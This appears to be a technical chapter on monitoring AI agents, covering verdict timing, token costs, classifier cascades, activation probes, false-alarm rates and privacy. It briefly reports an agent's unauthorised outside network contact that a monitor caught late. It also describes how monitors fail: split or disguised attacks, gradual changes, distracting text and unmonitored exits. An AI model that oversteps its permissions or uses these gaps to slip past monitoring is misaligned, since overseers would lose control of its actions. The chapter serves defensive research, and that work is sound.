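Even a monitor in the right position is too late if its verdict arrives after the action has had an irreversible effect.

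| Timing of the verdict | What can happen first | Where it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking: the action waits | Nothing, if the wait covers every related action | Anywhere, and necessary for effects that nobody can undo |
| Parallel: the agent continues during the check | Any step that finishes before the verdict | Work with no outside effect |
| After the fact: the monitor reviews a record | The action and everything that follows from it | Changes that somebody can find and fully reverse |

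Many toolkits block less than their users would expect. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, the pause stopped only the branch of work awaiting approval. Suppose an agent asks to pay a supplier and, in the same step, to email the supplier that the money is on its way. A manager could reject the payment and find that the email had gone out while the payment was awaiting approval.

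When Khan ran live models on unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural tasks from an existing benchmark, models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw had no effect. A prompt injection could still trigger it. Cancelling a run was also unreliable. In some frameworks, an action took effect after the user was notified that the run had stopped. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds all of a run's actions during a pause. It added about a millisecond per change and stopped every failure found in the tests. Like Anderson's mechanism, it works only if every action must pass through it.

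A check that runs in parallel with the agent may block a tool call too late, as in the default mode of the OpenAI Agents SDK. Pydantic AI Harness avoids this by holding tool calls until the check finishes. Even a look-up may need to wait if it goes to an outside website, because the request itself can carry confidential data.

A monitor's verdict can arrive minutes after the action it concerns. Crosley summarises an OpenAI report, updated in September 2026, in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot about twelve minutes after the network request. A later review found other outside connections that the monitor had rated too low. OpenAI responded in part by adding new blocks on network access, which don't depend on timely detection.

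Saltzer and Schroeder considered this approach under the name "compromise recording". If an army learns that somebody has copied its battle plan, it can write a new one, so reliable detection may be enough. They noted that computer systems seldom used the method, because a clever intruder could undo the damage and erase the record. A late verdict is therefore acceptable only if the agent can't alter the record, somebody can restore the earlier state, nobody outside has received or relied on the change, and no other work has yet built on the mistake. A draft in the office's own files can meet these conditions, but a sent email with confidential figures can't, because deleting it doesn't undo the disclosure.

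Claude Code lets most edits inside a project skip the classifier because developers keep earlier versions of their files and can review the changes later. Developers can recover only saved versions, so the classifier needs information about unsaved work before a destructive command runs. Some files can also change how the agent or other programs behave as soon as those files are loaded, so the harness doesn't exempt edits to its own settings. The classifier reviews the code when the agent later sends it to a shared repository.

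*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general method. The monitor surrounds the virtual machine in which the agent runs, so file changes and network requests must pass through it whether they come from a tool or from a script the agent wrote. It decides just before an effect becomes irreversible, which may be long after the agent proposes it. It can release or refuse the effect, or defer the decision while the agent continues.

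How the monitor holds back an action's effects until it has checked them depends on the kind of effect. It applies file changes to a copy that only the agent can use. If the agent sends a request and needs only a confirmation, the monitor can hold the request and return a placeholder reply. If the agent needs the real answer, the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before the request goes out.

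Waiting gives the monitor more evidence. Suppose an untrusted guide tells the agent to install a program that runs whenever someone saves a new version of a project. Many legitimate projects do this, so the installation alone doesn't reveal an attack. If the program then tries to send out a secret key, the monitor can refuse the request and discard the installation too, because it exists only in the temporary copy.

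On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, about the same as the 82.7% it completed without a defence. Hempel and colleagues also tried a strict version that refused every effect its fixed policy couldn't approve. Any improvement in stopping attacks was within the variation between runs, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. The monitor added about two milliseconds to each file operation and slightly more than one to each network request.

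The guarantee that nothing leaves without a decision depends on the virtual machine having no unmonitored exits. Even then, the decision may still be wrong. The monitor tracks which data came from which source, but it can lose track if the agent deliberately disguises a value. A language model usually decides the cases that the fixed policy leaves open, and the untrusted material it reads might mislead it. The model can decide only those cases, so a company can set the fixed policy to refuse whatever the company would never want a model to release.

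The accounts agent could work on a copy of the ledger while the monitor waited for more evidence. The monitor could also hold a bank transfer while the agent checked other invoices, but it would have to decide before the agent needed the bank's reply. The office could not treat the invoice as paid until the monitor had decided.

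## What it costs to monitor the complete prompt

A monitor that checks the assembled prompt before every model call mostly rereads text it has already checked. The agent's model rereads the same text, so the cost of monitoring relative to running the agent depends more on the monitor's price per token than on the length of the task.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose an agent starts with S tokens of instructions, messages and notes, every step adds c tokens, and the task takes N steps. The prompt at step n contains S + cn tokens, so reading every prompt in full takes:

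(S + c) + (S + 2c) + … + (S + Nc) = NS + cN(N + 1)/2 tokens

A monitor that reads each piece of text once, when it first appears, reads only S + cN tokens.

With S = 10,000, c = 2,000 and N = 50, full reading takes 500,000 + 2,550,000 = 3.05 million tokens, while reading everything once takes 110,000. The ratio between them grows with the number of steps because the full-reading formula contains the square of N. At 100 steps, full reading takes 11.1 million tokens and reading everything once takes 210,000.

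Prompt caching reduces the difference. The provider can keep the intermediate results from processing a prompt. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the model reuses those results and processes only what follows. Suppose the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for the reused text. In the 50-step example, the monitor pays full price for 110,000 tokens and a tenth for the other 2.94 million, equivalent to 404,000 tokens at full price. Discounts differ between providers and change over time, so a company should use its own provider's prices. Caching doesn't remove the quadratic growth. With the same discount, 100 steps cost the equivalent of about 1.3 million full-price tokens.

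To benefit from caching, the monitor's prompt has to begin the same way each time, so its own fixed instructions should come first, then the agent's prompt, and the question last. Similarly, Anthropic explains that the two stages of Claude Code's auto mode receive the same input except for the final instruction, so the second stage reuses almost everything the first has processed. After compaction, the agent's prompt no longer matches the stored text, and processing the new version costs full price. Stored results also work only with the model that produced them, so a monitor that runs on a different model can't use the agent's.

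Running the agent already means paying for the same growing prompts, usually with the same kind of discount. If the monitor's price per token is a tenth of the agent's, reading every prompt adds about 10% to the agent's input cost, whether the task takes five steps or 500. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a monitor as capable as the agent could double the cost. A monitor that writes out its reasoning at every step also costs more than one that answers yes or no.

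A more expensive monitor isn't always much better. *AutoRAS* (2026) compares four models as monitors on 100 recorded agent runs, with nine yes-or-no questions about each run. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered all 900 questions for $0.17 and got 96.2% right. GPT-5.4 cost $4.89 and got 96.4% right. But the agents in these runs were solving exam and mathematics problems, and if most of the failures being checked for were rare, a monitor could score well by usually answering no.

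Price seems to matter more when an agent may be hiding its aims. *Training deliberative monitors for black box scheming* reports that a small open model trained to detect such behaviour did so better than several cheap commercial models and cost less to run. The strongest commercial models did better than the small model but cost more.

### What a monitor misses when it reads only new text

An incremental monitor approves each piece of text once and relies on that approval for the rest of the task. This leaves a check-to-use gap, because later text can change what an earlier piece means. Like a monitor that reads a prompt in separate segments, it never compares the manager's 600-dollar limit in the first prompt with a 640-dollar invoice that arrives at step five.

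In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in monitors that protect Anthropic's chat models. The older system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers could get past it by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, or by getting a reply that could be recognised as harmful only when read alongside the request. The researchers replaced both classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the conversation.

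Paid attackers then tried to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate per query. The new system needed 50% more computing because a larger model now read the output.

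OpenAI changed its monitoring of long-running agents for a related reason. After several incidents, it paused internal use of a new model and rebuilt the safeguards to judge whole sequences of actions. It wanted the monitor to address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action was allowed.

An incremental monitor can also keep notes. Xu cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an attacker spread a harmful change over several proposed changes to a program. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between the proposals to the existing monitors cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%. Tracking these links worked better than giving monitors more of the raw history. But a note-taking monitor has to choose what to record before it has read the rest. In the accounts office, it would need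 to record the 600-dollar limit before reading the invoice that exceeds it.

### A cheap monitor first, an expensive one when needed

A cascade runs a cheap monitor on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap monitor flags. If the cheap monitor costs a per prompt, the expensive one costs b, and the cheap one flags a share e of prompts, the average cost is:

a + eb

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the small classifier was about a third of the size of the large one and flagged about 10% of traffic. If b is 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. To save much more, the researchers had to reduce the compute used by the first stage, so they replaced the small classifier with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute and flagged 5.5% of traffic. The average then falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43,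 which agrees with the reduction they report.

| System | Computing needed (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
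| Probe, then a larger classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Some of the savings come from newer models and better engineering, which alone cut the cost of the larger classifier to a third. The rates for the two cascades are based on five vulnerabilities and one, respectively, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The final refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them.

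The table doesn't show how much computing the monitor uses relative to the model it protects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original version added 23.7% to the model's own computing. If the older system in the table had about the same overhead, the final one would add less than 1%.

In a cascade, the expensive monitor reviews only what the cheap monitor flags. The cheap monitor can have many false positives, because a flag only leads to a second look, but the cascade cannot correct its misses. The expensive monitor may also wrongly clear something the cheap one rightly flagged, as happened in auto mode.

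These results are for chat. Agents add a difficulty, because once a suspicious passage enters an agent's prompt, every later prompt contains it. A low-compute monitor that scores the whole prompt might then flag every remaining step. If the passage arrived at step 10 of 50, the high-compute monitor would have to read 41 prompts, and most of the compute saving would disappear. The harness could save the high-compute monitor's verdict on the passage, but that verdict wouldn't account for how later text might change the passage's meaning.

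### Probes that read the model's internal state

As a language model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in one layer after another. A linear probe multiplies the activations by a set of learned weights and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. If h stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a learned constant, the score is:

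σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Developers find the weights by training the probe on examples labelled harmful or harmless.

The probe reads what the model computed from the actual prompt, so it can't receive an older or shorter version than the model did. It can also cover text that an outside monitor can't read, such as OpenAI's encrypted compaction item if OpenAI ran the probe. But whoever runs the probe needs access to the model's internals, so an accounts office that buys an agent from a provider has to rely on the provider's probes.

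Probes need little computation because they reuse what the model has already computed. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations to read the same token, or some 21,000 times as many. In the earlier *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model.

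The limits on what a monitor can infer from its input also apply to probes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a model's activations contain no information about future behaviour beyond what is in the model's complete input, because the model computes them from that input. A probe therefore can't distinguish a true invoice from a false one if nothing in the prompt does.

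Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested how much monitors gain from having the activations from the original run. The monitors had to predict whether a user's hint or an injected instruction had changed the model's answer. The researchers trained some monitors on the original run and others on replays in which they had paraphrased the text, packed the conversation into one message or added a system message.

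The monitors trained on the original run beat the best replay on every model, but by no more than 0.014 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original run helped more when paraphrasing the prompt changed what the model did. An investigator could therefore replay a recorded session later and recover most of the signal, but the model would have to process the whole prompt again.

### Probes on long prompts

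Early probes averaged their scores over all the tokens in a prompt, which works badly when the prompt is long. A 100-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt accounts for only one in 9,000 of the scores being averaged. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways around this while building probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They placed harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of program code. They also tested harmless coding requests in prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the results for some of their probes and for two language models that read the text instead.

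| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 43.4% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 44.8% |
| Probe that uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
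| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 20.7% |

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves the dilution problem but lets any single token cause a false alarm. One such probe flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens is a compromise that keeps one odd token from deciding the result. The researchers selected this probe for further tests. They trained it only on short prompts, whereas training an attention probe on long ones as well took 22 times the resources.

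The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. A cascade that sent only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. Disguised attacks remain a problem for every monitor in the table, and the probe missed about twice as many as Flash. The long prompts were artificial, with one harmful request placed among code, whereas an agent's prompt mixes messages, tool calls and results.

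In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a newer probe on agent sessions of up to 221,000 tokens. The probe keeps a small internal state and updates it with each token, so it can take earlier text into account without rereading it. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the session is. In the 50-step example, the probe would score each of the 110,000 tokens once, provided the harness saved the probe's state between steps.

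The researchers labelled individual parts of each session, such as one request or one action, and trained the probe on about a million of them. They then set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate set. In the test, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful parts, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. For whole sessions, the two were much closer, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe's main advantage at this threshold was therefore in locating harm within a session. The comparison favours the probe because it had specialised training, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy.

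The probe also flagged 21% of the harmless parts of harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% of the parts of entirely harmless sessions. The language model that produced the labels may have mislabeled some of that 21%. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56%, and the language models flagged fewer than 0.1%. The language models were also better than the probe at separating isolated harmful requests from harmless ones when few false alarms were acceptable.

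An alarm also has to come early enough. The probe's first alarm came during the first harmful part in 56% of the 2,828 harmful sessions, before it in 10% and after it in 28%. The remaining 6% had no alarm. If the first harmful part is a payment, an alarm during a later part doesn't prevent it.

Each probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, and all of these probes target misuse by the user. A probe for cyberattacks won't detect that an agent is paying the wrong supplier. Many probes can run together, though, without slowing the model much. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 very small probes on a model at once, and the model still produced text at 97% to 98% of its usual rate. Their probes averaged 80.5% accuracy over 24 tasks, so running more of them widens coverage but doesn't make any single verdict reliable.

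### When more text makes the verdict worse

A monitor that receives the complete prompt has more evidence, but also more text that can distract it. She et al. found that attaching harmless documents to a request can change a monitor's verdict, usually for the worse. For monitors that judge the model's reply, the documents changed 8.4% of verdicts on average. When the researchers examined 150 of these changes, 64% were from right to wrong.

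A monitor's reliability on requests didn't predict its reliability on replies. GPT-oss-20B was the second steadiest of the five monitors on requests but the least steady on replies.

Four of the five monitors changed fewer of their verdicts on replies when the documents were random rather than relevant. A harness is designed to retrieve relevant documents, so a monitor that reads an agent's prompt sees the more distracting kind.

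Long sessions affect some models much more than others. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu varied the length of simulated agent sessions from 2 to 64 turns. The monitors again had to detect a leak of another customer's data, but this time they received two runs of each session and a rule for comparing them. As the sessions got longer, five of the seven models stayed level or improved by up to nine points. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points, falling from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones.

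The average over all seven models fell smoothly, which hid this split, and the short-session results did not predict it. With only one run, the monitors scored at chance at every length, as the accuracy bound requires. With two runs, the models that declined had the evidence they needed but did not use it. Both of these models are fairly old, and newer ones may decline less, but a company can only find out by testing its monitor on sessions as long as the ones its agents run.

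### False alarms over a whole task

An error rate that seems small for one check can be large for a task. At the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 checked actions is:

1 − (1 − 0.004)^200 ≈ 55%

The average is 0.8 false alarms per task. To keep the chance of any false alarm during a task at 5%, the rate per check would have to be about 0.026%, a sixteenth of the measured rate.

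This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Gao points out that otherwise the chance of at least one error could be anywhere between the rate for one check and the sum over all checks, here 0.4% and 80%. In full-prompt monitoring, errors probably cluster, because successive prompts share most of their text. A harmless invoice that resembles an injection could trigger the monitor at every later step, while most other tasks trigger no alarm.

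A company should therefore measure false alarms per task, as Alfano and colleagues did when they set their threshold. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of harmless tasks will set off an alarm, it needs to test at least 59 independent harmless tasks without any alarms, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299. All the steps of one task count as a single example.

Gao tested probes on AgentDojo and found that a probe can score well overall but perform poorly at the thresholds a company would use. One probe scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed an injected instruction. Two other monitors, set for a 10% false alarm rate, raised false alarms in 19% and 20% of cases. Gao counted alarms over ten attempts at each task, which is stricter than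 counting them over a single run, and had slightly fewer harmful cases than planned.

Harmful actions are also rare in ordinary work, so most alarms will be false. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with a 0.4% false positive rate raises about 40 false alarms for each real one, even if it catches every harmful action. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. If every alarm instead stopped the task or called the manager, the same error rate would make long tasks impractical.

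### Delay

If the harness holds tool calls until the monitor's verdict arrives, as Pydantic AI Harness does, the monitor can check the prompt while the agent's model generates its response. If the model takes eight seconds and the monitor three, the check adds no delay. A check on the tool call itself can't start until the model has written the call, so it always adds its full duration. At one second per call, that is 50 seconds for a task with 50 calls.

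Even a probe causes some delay if the system waits for its scores before releasing text. Alfano and colleagues measured this on four graphics processors with 64 users at once. When the probe shared one of the processors, the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and total output fell by 4.8%. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%. But five processors then produced slightly less than four did without the probe, so output per processor fell by about 20%.

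*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a software library for running probes, lets developers choose between two modes. An inline probe makes generation wait for its score, while an asynchronous probe runs in parallel, so its score may come too late. For inline probes, developers can set a time limit and decide whether generation continues or stops when the probe exceeds it. For a payment agent, generation should stop, because otherwise anything that slows the probe past the limit would disable the check.

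### Hostile text and private data

A language model that monitors the complete prompt is exposed to any injection in it, which is why auto mode withholds tool results from its classifier. A probe doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't just tell it to approve, but can still change the wording until the score falls. The high miss rates for disguised attacks suggest this often works. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on their model, and the probe reduced the share that would have got through from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would resist an attacker who could adapt to it.

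A company can combine a monitor that reads everything with one that reads only the user's messages and the actions, and let either one block an action. An injection would then have to mislead the first monitor and also lead to an action that looked legitimate to the second. The combined false positive rate would be at most the sum of the two rates, so two monitors with rates of 0.4% each would block no more than 0.8% of harmless actions.

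Monitoring the complete prompt also reduces privacy. The accounts agent's prompts contain bank details, correspondence and perhaps salaries. If another provider runs the monitor, the company sends all of this to a second organisation. People who review alarms may read it too, and because most alarms are false, most of what they read will be about harmless work.

Storing prompts adds to the exposure. If the monitor saved every assembled prompt in the 50-step example, it would store 3.05 million tokens, and an account number from the first prompt would appear 50 times. It could instead save each new piece once, with a list of the pieces in each prompt, and still be able to reconstruct every prompt. Gao recommends access control and minimal retention for such logs. A probe can run beside the model and save only its scores, but if the agent's user disputes a block, a reviewer has only a score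 to examine.

### Five approaches compared

The table uses the 50-step example and leaves out the monitor's own instructions. The figures for action-only monitoring are based on a user message of 50 tokens, tool calls of 100 tokens each, and a monitor that rereads the message and all earlier calls at every step. Monitoring an agent that writes long files through its tool calls would take many more tokens.

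| Approach | Tokens the monitor reads | What it is suited to catch | What it misses | Exposure to hostile text and private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 50 | Openly harmful requests | Everything that the harness adds | Low |
| Incremental | 110,000 | Harm contained in one new piece of text | Harm that depends on several pieces | High, but it reads each piece only once |
| Full prompt | 3.05 million; equivalent to 404,000 with caching | Harm that depends on any text in the prompt | Cases where long or distracting text misleads it | High, and highest if it stores every prompt |
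| Action only | 130,000; equivalent to about 18,000 with caching | Actions that conflict with the user's request | False values from documents and tool results | Lower, though tool calls can contain private data |
| Activation probe | None separately; it scores 110,000 as the model processes them | Kinds of harm that its developers trained it on | Other kinds of harm, and many disguised attacks | Can't be given instructions; can keep scores without text |
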